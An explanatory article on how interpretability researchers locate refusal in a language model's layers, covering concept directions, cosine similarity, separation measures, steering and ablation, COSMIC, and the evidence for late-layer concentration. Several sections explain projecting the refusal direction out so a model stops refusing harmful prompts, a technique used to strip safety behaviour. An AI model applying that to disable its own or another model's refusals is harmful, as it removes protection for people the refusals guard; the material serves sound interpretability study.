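# Which layers of a language model encode behaviours such as refusal: the evidence from cosine similarity between concept directions

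## Concept directions and the layers of a language model

Chat models refuse some requests, such as a request for instructions for making a nerve agent. Before producing the first word of its reply, the model processes the request through a fixed sequence of computations called layers. To find the layer at which the refusal is settled, interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, represent refusal as a direction in the model's internal activations. They find directions for other behaviours and for subjects such as politics or weapons in the same way, then measure the angles between these directions at each layer.

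Studies often find that a behaviour's direction is strongest, steadiest or most distinct in roughly the last third of a model's layers, a finding called late-layer concentration. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers, the directions for refusal and harmfulness are closest together around layer 12 and furthest apart from layer 20 to layer 28. To compare models of different sizes, we can use relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the model's number of layers. Layers 20 to 28 have relative depths of roughly 0.63 to 0.88. The late layers may determine the model's behaviour, but the angles between directions are not enough to show this.

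### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers ($d$ is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer then adds another vector to each token's vector, and the running sum is called the token's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because layers pass information to one another only by reading from it and adding to it, and the stream itself does no processing.

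Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The attention term carries information from one token's stream to another's, and the MLP term (for multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms each token's vector separately. The formula leaves out some rescaling. Applying it again and again, back to the starting vector $h_0$, gives

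$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right).$$

The residual stream at layer 30 is a sum, and whatever layer 12 added is still one of its terms. A later layer can cancel that term only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some components do this, including neurons whose output direction is nearly opposite to the input direction they respond to.

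An experiment in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) added a direction for harm at layer 10 of a multilingual model. This raised the log-probability of a refusal token, read at that layer, by 1.7 nats (natural-log units). The gain faded within about two layers, and by layer 18 the altered run was no closer to refusing than the unaltered one. The measurement doesn't show whether later layers subtracted the added vector or outweighed it.

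Each layer adds its output to the sum of earlier outputs, so the size of a component at a late layer is a running total and does not show which layers contributed to it. A component that is large at layer 30 may have been added at layer 29 or at layer 11.

### A direction from two sets of prompts

The geometric approach relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept works this way, from a weak version, that some do. There is good support for the weak version, but the strong version has known counterexamples.

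A concept direction is a vector in the residual stream that separates inputs with some property from inputs without it. The usual way to find one is the difference of means. Take a set $D^+$ of prompts with the property and a contrasting set $D^-$, run the model on both, record the residual stream at one layer $\ell$ and one token position $t$, and subtract the averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h^{(\ell,t)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h^{(\ell,t)}(x).$$

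Many papers, *HARC* among them, then divide $v$ by its length, which gives a unit vector $\hat v$.

Suppose a model's activations had only three dimensions. Two prompts that it refuses produce the activations $(3, 1, 5)$ and $(5, 3, 5)$, with mean $(4, 2, 5)$. Two prompts that it answers produce $(0, 3, 1)$ and $(2, 1, 1)$, with mean $(1, 2, 1)$. The difference between the means is $v = (3, 0, 4)$, which has length 5, so the unit vector is $\hat v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. The second coordinate of $v$ is zero because the activations have the same mean in that coordinate in both sets, although it varies between prompts. Projecting each activation onto $\hat v$ (multiplying coordinate by coordinate and summing) gives 5.8 and 7.0 for the refused prompts and 0.8 and 2.0 for the answered ones, so this single number separates the two sets.

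A concept direction computed from two sets of prompts captures every average difference between them, including those the experimenter did not intend. The refusal direction, which goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024), usually comes from comparing harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmless prompts that it answers. These prompts differ in subject as well as in the response they get. A topic direction separates prompts on one subject from prompts on others, regardless of how the model responds. Distinguishing a refusal direction from a topic direction requires prompts that match in topic and wording and differ only in whether the model should refuse.

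### Cosine similarity and its chance level

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths. If the toy model also had a topic direction $w = (0, 3, 4)$, the cosine between $w$ and $v$ would be $16/25 = 0.64$, an angle of about 50 degrees, and doubling $w$ would not change that value.

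A cosine similarity of 0.64 is unremarkable in three dimensions but would be very large in a real model. In three dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so more than a third of random pairs are at least that closely aligned or opposed. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives the spread for $d$ dimensions. If the space is rotated so that the first unit vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second unit vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages $1/d$. The cosine itself averages zero, also by symmetry, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 4{,}096$ that is $1/64$, or about 0.016, which puts a cosine of 0.64 about forty standard deviations from the mean.

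*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) treats any cosine more than 0.05 from zero as more than three standard deviations from chance in models with between 2,560 and 4,096 dimensions. That is correct at 4,096 dimensions, but at 2,560 the threshold should be about 0.06. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) instead measures the chance level directly, using random vectors. The refusal direction at layer 20 has a cosine of −0.18 with a persona direction in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, while every pairing with a random vector stays within 0.05 of zero.

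Real activations, however, cluster in some parts of the space, a property called anisotropy (*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, 2024). Two directions can therefore have a cosine similarity above the threshold for random vectors even if they are barely related.

A direction also depends on the method used to compute it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares two directions for the contrast between refusals and wrong answers, both at the same layer. One is the difference of means, and the other comes from a probe, a classifier trained to tell individual refusals from individual wrong answers. Their cosine similarity is 0.46, compared with about 0.02 by chance in that model, so the two directions are clearly related but far from identical.

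A concept's direction also changes from layer to layer. Vectors from different layers have the same number of coordinates, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that they can be compared because the residual stream is additive. But in the four models studied in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), the cosine similarity between a concept's steering directions at different layers falls to about 0.5 when the layers are two apart and almost to chance when they are eight apart. The study therefore computes the cosine between two concepts within each layer, then averages across layers.

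### Adding a direction and projecting it out

A direction that separates refused prompts from answered ones might still be a by-product, something that accompanies refusal and that no later layer uses. Observation cannot exclude this. Researchers therefore change the residual stream while the model runs and look at what it then writes. Adding a direction, or steering, means replacing $h$ at some layer by

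$$h' = h + \alpha \hat v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Projecting a direction out, or ablation, removes whatever part of $h$ lies along it:

$$h' = h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v.$$

In the toy model, adding $\hat v$ with $\alpha = 5$ to the answered prompt $(2, 1, 1)$ gives $(5, 1, 5)$ and raises its projection from 2.0 to 7.0, well into the refused range. Projecting $\hat v$ out of the refused prompt $(5, 3, 5)$ gives $(0.8, 3, -0.6)$, whose projection is zero. Neither operation changes the second coordinate. A projection of zero is somewhat below the answered prompts' average of 1.4, so it is not a neutral value.

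These operations count as causal tests because the prompt stays the same and only one component of the activation changes. Adding the direction tests whether it is sufficient to make the model refuse a harmless prompt, and projecting it out tests whether it is necessary for the model to refuse a harmful one. Arditi and colleagues found that it was both. Careful researchers repeat the procedure with a random vector of the same length, since a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model.

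Even a clean positive result shows only that the layers *after* the intervention respond to the direction. It does not show that the layer where the intervention was made computed the direction, or that the direction is the only thing inside the model that matters for the behaviour. Barez and colleagues make the second point about refusal. Nguyen and colleagues ran into the same problem when they steered models to acknowledge hints in their written reasoning. Vectors built from differences of means were almost perpendicular to vectors found by optimisation, with cosines no larger than 0.04, yet the two kinds had comparable effects. Those effects were small in the setting where they measured the cosines, which makes the comparison less striking. Still, a low cosine between two directions does not guarantee that they have different effects.

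### Recognising, settling and wording

Asking where a model refuses conflates several things a layer may do. A layer may help detect what a prompt is about, including whether it is harmful, help determine the kind of response, such as a refusal, an answer or a polite deflection, or help determine the response's wording. A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts could reflect any of these, because they usually occur together. For example, when a prompt is about weapons, the model refuses and the reply begins with an apology.

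A model can recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts already registered as dangerous at layer 20, but the model still gave harmful answers. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traced recognition and refusal to different token positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations group by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model will accept is grouped with other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn, the same request is grouped with those the model accepts.

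Zhao and colleagues then tested the difference causally. They appended to harmless instructions a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to which the model should answer "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although it made the model refuse the same instructions when the question was not appended. This is good evidence that the two directions have different roles. The result also means that a direction has a position in the text as well as a layer, so a study that examines only one position can miss one of them.

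The wording of a refusal can also change while the model mostly still refuses. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) asked Gemma-2-9B about its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions), which it normally refuses to discuss, using phrases about being a language model. At layer 20 of 42, they added the direction that separates harmful from ordinary prompts. The model still refused in more than 80% of cases, but its use of words about danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random vectors of equal size gave between 1.13 and 2.16. The test used only ten prompts and counted words from a fixed list, but the rate rose on all ten. Layer 20 is slightly before the middle of the model, so what shapes the wording of a refusal need not enter the residual stream late.

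*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on ordinary text. Simple classifiers could read the contextual meaning of a word best around the middle layers. Decoding the unfinished stream at that depth, as if it were the final one, gave a provisional next-token prediction that was still spread over many candidates. The prediction narrowed from about the midpoint on, and neurons that promote particular tokens were most common at about 85% of depth. Models therefore broadly recognise meaning before they choose wording. The study doesn't show where a model settles on a response, because the models weren't given requests they might refuse.

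A model runs through all its layers once for every token it writes, and each new token can draw on the streams of the tokens before it. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the harm direction faded within two layers, but it did produce refusals when the experiment kept applying it across the generated text. A refusal may therefore take shape over several words of the reply. If so, a single layer number is not enough to identify where the model settled on refusing.

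## Ways of comparing directions layer by layer

Most studies of refusal read the residual stream at one of the last few tokens before the reply and vary only the layer. Some compare the directions of two concepts. Others compare a concept's direction at one layer with its direction at another, or with the activations of individual prompts. Still others measure how well a direction separates two sets of prompts. These methods measure different things and can pick out different layers of the same model.

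### Two concepts at the same layer

Researchers can compare refusal with a topic by computing a difference of means for each at every layer, using the same token position for both, and taking the cosine between the two. The resulting curve against depth shows whether the average change that goes with refusal points the same way as the one that goes with the topic. It doesn't show the size of either change, because cosine similarity ignores length.

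*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compares the directions for three reasons for not answering: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would conflict with human values. The prompts in each pair share a template and differ in one slot, which might hold the title of a real novel in one prompt and an invented novel in the other. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the ambiguity direction becomes more similar to the missing-knowledge direction with depth and less similar to the human-values direction. A claim that a direction becomes more distinct with depth therefore needs to name the concept it is compared with.

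Two directions should come from the same layer when they are compared. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* compares vectors built from different question sets on Gemma-3 12B. The vectors from two question sets and from pooled questions have cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with one another, but the vector from another question set aligns with none of them. That vector comes from layer 3, so its low cosines may reflect the difference in layer rather than in questions. A related comparison in the same study avoids this problem by rebuilding the vectors at a common layer.

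The method of averaging over layers also affects the results. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, averaging the vectors and then taking one cosine, instead of averaging the cosines, changes the results by a factor of about eight. Across 36 pairs of directions in four models, the kinds of prompt or choice that the two directions came from explained 60% of the variation in cosine similarity, and relative depth explained another 4.5%. Directions built in similar ways tended to become more similar with depth, while self-report directions stayed nearly perpendicular to directions taken from the model's choices. Most of these measurements stop at a relative depth of about 0.75, so they cover little of the last third of the layers.

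### One concept at every pair of layers

A second procedure is to compute one concept's direction at all $L$ layers, then the cosine similarity between every pair of these directions. Papers usually show the resulting $L \times L$ grid as a heatmap. The diagonal is always 1, and a square block of high values along it marks a run of layers over which the direction barely changes. Some papers plot only the cosines between neighbouring layers, as a curve that shows how stable the direction is from one layer to the next.

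The additive residual stream makes it possible to say exactly what stability means. At a fixed token position, the difference of means after layer $\ell$ is

$$v_\ell = v_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell,$$

where $\delta_\ell$ is the difference between the average outputs of layer $\ell$ on the two sets of prompts. The cosine between $v_\ell$ and $v_{\ell-1}$ is close to 1 if $\delta_\ell$ is short compared with $v_{\ell-1}$, or if it points the same way. A stable stretch late in the model may therefore mean that the late layers add almost nothing to the contrast, or that they strengthen it. Cosine similarity cannot distinguish these cases, but the lengths of the vectors can.

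Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, tracks a direction for explaining things by analogy. The direction changes quickly over the earlier layers and then stabilises. Adding the direction consistently works best near the layer where it stabilises, which Xu takes to mean that the model has computed the concept by that point but has not yet selected particular words. On this reading, the stable layers mostly pass on what earlier layers produced.

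A direction's stability across layers also needs to be compared with a control. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, computes directions for 201 mathematical concepts in four models. Neighbouring layers have cosines of 0.88 to 0.90, and the heatmap falls into three blocks, with boundaries at about 25% and 70% of depth. Vectors built from randomly chosen texts, which represent no concept, have the same cosines between neighbouring layers and lose their similarity over the same distance. The drift is therefore a property of the residual stream, and the last block is not evidence of a late stage in processing the concepts. A researcher should check that random groups of prompts don't produce the same blocks before attributing those in a refusal heatmap to refusal.

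### Activations against a direction

Directions come from averages, so comparing them gives no information about individual prompts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which studies multiple-choice and open-ended questions, computes a refusal direction $r^{(\ell)}$ at each layer and then, for each question $x$,

$$s^{(\ell)}(x) = \cos\!\left(h^{(\ell)}(x),\, r^{(\ell)}\right).$$

A plot of $s^{(\ell)}(x)$ against depth shows the layers at which the activation for that question points towards refusal. The study's curves use activations at the last prompt token for Qwen3-8B but at the fifth from last for Llama-3.1-8B.

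Unlike a projection, this cosine also divides by the length of the activation. In the toy model of the previous section, the refused prompts $(3,1,5)$ and $(5,3,5)$ have projections of 5.8 and 7.0 but cosines of 0.98 and 0.91, so the two measures rank them in opposite orders. The answered prompts have cosines of 0.25 and 0.82. The second is high, even though the prompt was answered, because all four activations lie on the same side of the origin. Subtracting their overall mean, $(2.5, 2, 3)$, before taking cosines gives 0.83 and 0.92 for the refused prompts and −0.92 and −0.83 for the answered ones. Real activations also share a large common component, so *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports the average cosine between random activations both before and after centring them.

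A variant uses pairs of prompts or answers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and computes its cosine with the average difference. A high mean cosine shows that one direction describes most of the pairs well, while a low one means the average may describe hardly any of them. The score depends partly on how the experimenter matched the examples, because re-pairing them can change it even though the average difference stays the same.

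### How well a direction separates two sets

Activations generally grow with depth, so the length of the difference of means would tend to grow too, even if the two sets became no easier to tell apart. This makes the length alone an unreliable measure of how strongly a layer encodes refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) corrects for this growth by dividing the length by the average length of the activations at that layer.

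A more common approach is to project every prompt onto the direction and see how far the two sets of numbers overlap. Let $m_+$ and $m_-$ be the mean projections of the two sets, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ their standard deviations. Cohen's $d$ and the Fisher ratio are

$$d = \frac{m_+ - m_-}{s}, \qquad F = \frac{(m_+ - m_-)^2}{s_+^2 + s_-^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation pooled over both sets. Both compare the gap between the sets with the spread inside them. In the toy model the gap is 5.0 and each standard deviation is about 0.85, which gives $d \approx 5.9$ and $F \approx 17$.

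AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt from the first set has a higher projection than one from the second. A value of 0.5 means no separation. AUC reaches 1 once the sets stop overlapping, so unlike $d$ and $F$, it can't show that they move further apart in later layers.

Itai and colleagues measure separation in Qwen3-4B with a Fisher ratio computed on whole activation vectors. The ratio peaks at 2.65 at layer 21 (relative depth 0.58) for prompts that conflict with human values, and at 1.15 at layer 23 (relative depth 0.64) for missing knowledge. For prompts that differ in ambiguity, it doesn't rise notably in the middle layers, even though adding the ambiguity direction there changes how often the model declines to answer. Weak separation by this measure therefore doesn't rule out a causal effect.

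There may also be no meaningful peak. In Gangloff's four models, AUC rises over the first quarter of the layers and then stays between 0.72 and 0.79 up to the second-to-last layer. When the calculation was repeated on random halves of the texts for one 64-layer model, the highest value was at layer 24 in ten cases and at layer 60 in the other twenty. Reporting only the best layer would have made a flat curve look like an early or late peak. Word statistics from the same texts reached an AUC of 0.98, so vocabulary alone is enough for good separation.

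Fisher ratios and AUC need a two-way label, but a model may refuse a prompt on some attempts and answer it on others. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) give each prompt a refusal score between −1 and 1. A second model labels several sampled replies as refusals or answers, and the score weights these labels by the probability of each reply. At every layer, they compute the Pearson correlation between the prompts' refusal scores and their projections onto the refusal direction. In an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correlation peaks at 0.835 at layer 42, where a linear fit to the projections would account for about 70% of the variance in the scores. Unlike AUC with harmful and harmless labels, this correlation measures agreement with what the model did. It can still be high because the projections reflect topic, if the model mostly refuses prompts about one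 subject.

### How COSMIC selects a direction

A high correlation or a large Fisher ratio at a layer does not mean that a direction from that layer will change the model's response. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, use cosine similarity to test candidate directions by their effects. Earlier methods judged a direction by looking for stock phrases of refusal in the output, which fails when a model refuses in unusual words. COSMIC looks only at activations:

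1. It computes a difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts at every layer and at each of the last five token positions before the reply. A model with 32 layers yields 160 candidates.
2. At each layer, it takes the cosine between activations on harmful prompts and activations on harmless ones. The 10% of layers with the lowest cosines become the evaluation layers, where it measures the effect of every candidate.
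3. It adds each candidate direction during harmless prompts and projects it out during harmful ones. In each case it averages the resulting activations at the evaluation layers.
4. It takes the cosine between the altered harmless activations and the ordinary harmful ones, and the cosine between the altered harmful activations and the ordinary harmless ones. The candidate's score is the sum of the two.
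5. It selects the candidate with the highest score, leaving out directions that disturb harmless prompts too much and directions from the later layers.

A high score means that applying the direction makes one set's activations resemble the other's. The direction usually comes from a different layer than the ones used for evaluation. Siu and colleagues expect the evaluation layers to come after the layers where the model forms the concept of refusal. They also note that many of the selected directions come from layers where the average harmful and harmless activations are almost parallel. The best direction therefore often did not come from the layers where the two sets differ most.

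COSMIC follows Arditi and colleagues in discarding every candidate from the last 20% of layers, because a change made that late can move the activations towards the target without changing whether the model refuses. Llama-3.1-70B shows a related problem. The similarity peaks between layers 25 and 35 at four of the five token positions, but at the last token of the prompt it surges after layer 35. Siu and colleagues attribute the surge to that token being close to the first token of the reply, where COSMIC takes its measurements. For the last position, they therefore also drop candidates from layers beyond the typical peak of the other four.

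Because of these exclusions, COSMIC cannot show that the last fifth of a model has no useful refusal direction. Still, in seven of eight models, the version that adds a direction and projects it out took the direction from a layer at a relative depth between 0.31 and 0.61, well before the cut-off. In the eighth, Gemma-2-27B, it chose layer 0 and largely failed to change the responses. Siu and colleagues did not investigate which layers directly cause the refusal in the output.

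### Splitting two directions by their bisector

When two directions have a fairly high cosine similarity, it is natural to ask how much they share. One way to split them starts from the unit vectors $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ and takes their bisector, the unit vector halfway between them:

$$u = \frac{\hat a + \hat b}{\|\hat a + \hat b\|}.$$

The shared part of each direction is its projection onto $u$, and the specific part is whatever remains. Let $c = \hat a \cdot \hat b$ be the cosine similarity. Since both vectors have length 1,

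$$\|\hat a + \hat b\|^2 = 1 + 2c + 1 = 2(1+c),$$

and the length of the shared part is

$$\hat a \cdot u = \frac{1 + c}{\sqrt{2(1+c)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}.$$

The two parts are perpendicular and their squared lengths add up to 1, so the length of the specific part is

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{1+c}{2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}.$$

The two parts of $\hat b$ have the same lengths. If $c = 0.75$, the shared part has length 0.94 and the specific part 0.35. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports peak cosines of 0.70 to 0.79, with shared parts of 0.92 to 0.95 and specific parts of 0.32 to 0.39. The formulas give the same lengths for those cosines.

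The two lengths follow from the cosine, so they add no evidence. They can also make the overlap look larger than it is, because two perpendicular directions, with a cosine of 0, still have a "shared" part of length 0.71. The shared part of $\hat a$ is $(\hat a + \hat b)/2$, which leaves $(\hat a - \hat b)/2$ as its specific part. The specific part of $\hat b$ is the same vector with the opposite sign, so the two specific parts are not separate findings. The split is informative only if a further experiment uses the parts, for example by testing whether projections onto each one predict refusal.

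### Three findings behind one phrase

Saying that a concept direction is concentrated in the late layers can mean that it separates two sets of prompts most strongly there, that it changes direction least from one late layer to the next, or that it is least similar there to the directions of other concepts. García-Ferrero and colleagues' correlation is evidence of strong separation. Xu's analogy direction changes little from layer to layer, although Xu finds that this stability begins in the upper-middle layers. *HARC* reports low similarity between concepts, with a wide angle between the refusal and harmfulness directions at layers 20 to 28 of Llama-3.1-8B.

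How distinct a direction looks depends heavily on which other directions it is compared with. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computes 1,036 concept directions. At layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth versus coldness has a median cosine of 0.163 with the others, but a cosine of 0.943 with the nearest one, empathy versus indifference.

Separation, stability and distinctness can peak at different depths, even in a very small model. Suppose a model has five layers, and that its refusal and topic directions lie in a plane. From each layer to the next, the refusal direction turns by 40, 30, 20 and 5 degrees. Its angle to the topic direction is 20, 30, 45, 80 and 60 degrees at the five layers. The gap between refused and answered prompts and the spread within each set both grow with depth:

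| Layer | Gap between means | Spread within each set | Separation (Cohen's $d$) | Cosine with previous layer | Cosine with topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | 0.94 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.0 | **3.0** | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 7 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.94 | **0.17** |
| 5 | 8 | 5.0 | 1.6 | **1.00** | 0.50 |

Separation between refused and answered prompts is strongest at layer 3, a relative depth of 0.6. The refusal direction is most distinct from the topic at layer 4 and most stable at layer 5. A study would therefore report late-layer concentration if it measured distinctness or stability, but not if it measured separation. The uncorrected gap between the means also peaks at layer 5, although refused and answered prompts overlap more there than at layer 3.

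## The view that behaviours are encoded in the late layers

Each token's starting vector identifies the token, so the residual stream contains the words of a prompt from the start. Some of the layers must then compute whether the model will refuse. Some researchers think that this takes most of the model's depth, and that early layers represent what a prompt says while an abstract behaviour such as refusal becomes a separate, readable direction only in the late layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggested in 2024 that safeguards act in the later layers.

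Mohammad's *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* gives a more recent version of this view. Mohammad learns a harm direction at each layer and projects the last token's activation onto it. The projection rises steadily with depth for harmful prompts but stays flat or oscillates for benign ones. Mohammad concludes that surface form appears early and a prompt's intent becomes clear later. However, activations generally grow with depth, so the curve for harmful prompts would rise even if the difference between harmful and benign prompts stayed constant relative to activation size. The flat curves for benign prompts don't rule this out, since a projection near zero stays near zero when everything is scaled up. AUC, correlation and cosine similarity provide better evidence because they don't depend on the overall scale of the activations.

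### Prompt form and refusal in one model

Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, measured both what a prompt says and what the model does with it, using Qwen3.5-VL-27B, which has 64 layers. They put each of 108 propositions into three forms: a statement, a question, and the same question followed by "Yes", which endorses the proposition again. The model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the reaffirmed questions. The topic is the same in all three forms, so it can't explain these differences.

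At every layer, including the first, a classifier that assigns each prompt to the form whose average activation is nearest is correct for at least 323 of the 324 prompts. Refusal takes more layers to become readable. Xu and colleagues computed a difference of means between refused and answered prompts at each layer and tested it on held-out prompts. The AUC first passes 0.95 at layer 31 (relative depth 0.48) and reaches 0.996 to 0.998 at layers 50 to 55 (relative depth 0.78 to 0.86). From layer 46 on, the direction from statement to question has a cosine similarity of −0.58 to −0.62 with the refusal direction, so turning a statement into a question moves the activation away from refusal. Xu and colleagues point out that separability alone cannot explain why the model refuses, because the three forms are already separable at layer 1.

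This is the most direct evidence for the late-layer view. In the same model and on the same prompts, the wording is fully readable at layer 1, while the response is most readable after three quarters of the layers. However, at layer 31, just before the model's midpoint, the direction already ranks 19 out of 20 pairs of refused and answered prompts correctly. The late layers therefore greatly improve a ranking that was already mostly right, reducing the errors from one pair in 20 to between one in 250 and one in 500. The AUC also pools prompts about different propositions, so it may partly reflect which propositions the model tends to refuse however they are worded.

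Xu and colleagues also intervened at different depths in 13 cases where the model refused the statement but neither of the other forms. While the model processed the reaffirmed question, they replaced its activations at the last two token positions with those from the statement, one layer at a time. They then measured how much of the gap between the two prompts' logits (the scores the model gives to candidate next tokens) this closed for the first token of the reply. The median fraction closed was at most 0.03 through layer 24, 0.13 at layer 33, 0.47 at layer 45 and 0.87 at layer 51, then stayed level until layer 60. In 14 further cases, the plateau was slightly lower, at 0.81 to 0.86.

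This curve shows the depth at which the difference reaches the last two positions of the prompt, the only ones the experiment replaced. The difference may have existed at other tokens well before that, so the curve doesn't establish that the refusal forms between layers 33 and 51. After an early replacement, the remaining layers still draw information from all the earlier tokens, which belong to the reaffirmed question, and this can undo the change. When Xu and colleagues replaced the last 21 positions at layer 52, the model refused in 12 of the 13 cases, but they didn't repeat this wider replacement at every depth.

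At layer 64, the end of the curve, the replacement closes the whole gap because the final activations directly determine the logits. Xu and colleagues therefore do not choose a layer by the size of the effect. A measure of how closely a layer is tied to the output tends to favour late layers in any model, whatever happens in earlier layers.

### Refusal scores in an 80-billion-parameter model

García-Ferrero and colleagues draw the most explicit conclusion about depth. In Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, which has 48 layers, their correlation between projections and refusal scores peaks at 0.835 at layer 42, a relative depth of 0.875. They take this as confirmation that refusal works mainly in the upper layers, where they say high-level meaning takes shape.

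This result is stronger evidence than a peak in harmful-versus-harmless separation would be, for two reasons. First, the judge that labelled the replies for the refusal score counted stock apologies as well as deflections, omissions and official narratives given in place of an answer. A direction that only predicted the word "sorry" would do badly on this score. Second, the model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and García-Ferrero and colleagues read the activation at the last token before this reasoning begins but score only the final answer. The late layers at that token therefore predict an answer the model writes much later.

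One weakness is that the two sides of the training set differ in topic. The refusal side contains 1,497 politically sensitive prompts, while the other side contains 3,712 prompts that include arithmetic, code and casual conversation. A direction representing the topic of Chinese politics would also separate most of these, which could explain the high correlation. It is less clear that topic could explain the late peak, since models can usually detect a topic from vocabulary in the early layers. Judging how concentrated the signal is would also require comparing the peak at layer 42 with the middle of the model. The peak would matter much less if the correlation were already 0.8 at layer 24 than if it were 0.4 there.

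### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

The late-layer view also requires refusal to become distinct from the model's representation of the prompt. Harmfulness is the obvious test case, since models are trained to refuse harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues studied this in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. In Llama 2, their harmfulness direction, taken at the end of the instruction, has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with their refusal direction, taken just before the reply. That is more than six times the standard deviation for random directions in a model with at least 4,096 dimensions, so the two directions are related, but only weakly.

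The better evidence that the directions do different things comes from an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a prompt could cause harm. On harmless requests, steering towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally did not. When asked about a harmful request, such as one to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly". Steering against the harmfulness direction changed this to "No", as one would expect if the model now took the request to be harmless. Steering towards refusal also produced "No", moving the model towards a word that usually goes with refusing, even though here the word denies that the request could cause harm.

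Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model assesses the input, while the refusal direction directly triggers tokens that express refusal. They also find that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. This fits the idea that refusal is an abstract behaviour whose direction is much the same whatever the request is about. The bomb example fits less well, because if the refusal direction mostly promotes refusing words, finding it late in the model may show where the model prepares its wording.

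The separation that Zhao and colleagues found is also between token positions rather than layers. The last token of the prompt passes through the same layers as the last token of the instruction. At each layer, the prompt's last token can draw on the instruction token's residual stream from the previous layer. A harmfulness signal at the instruction's last token in layer 14 could therefore contribute to refusal at the prompt's last token in layer 15.

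Chua and colleagues compared directions across layers, taking them at the same two positions in Llama-3.1-8B with 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The directions are most closely aligned near layer 12 (relative depth 0.38), then move apart until they are nearly perpendicular at layer 27 (relative depth 0.84). On the late-layer view, the model has something like a single signal for a bad request at layer 12, and by layer 27 it has separated what the request is from how to respond to it.

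To check this on generated text, Chua and colleagues computed two further directions from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of replies. The harmfulness direction compares harmful replies with benign ones, and the refusal direction compares refusals with harmful replies. At layer 12 all four directions overlap considerably. At layer 27 the prompt and reply directions for harmfulness are still aligned, as are the two for refusal. The harmfulness direction from prompts is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction from replies, and vice versa. The two reply directions are less distinct from each other, with a cosine similarity that falls from 0.45 at layer 12 to 0.27 at layer 27.

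The pattern isn't confined to one pair of tokens, and it may also hold across model sizes. Chua and colleagues score each layer by how far harmfulness and refusal have separated while each concept stays aligned between prompt and reply. The scores for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models follow roughly the same curve when plotted against relative depth.

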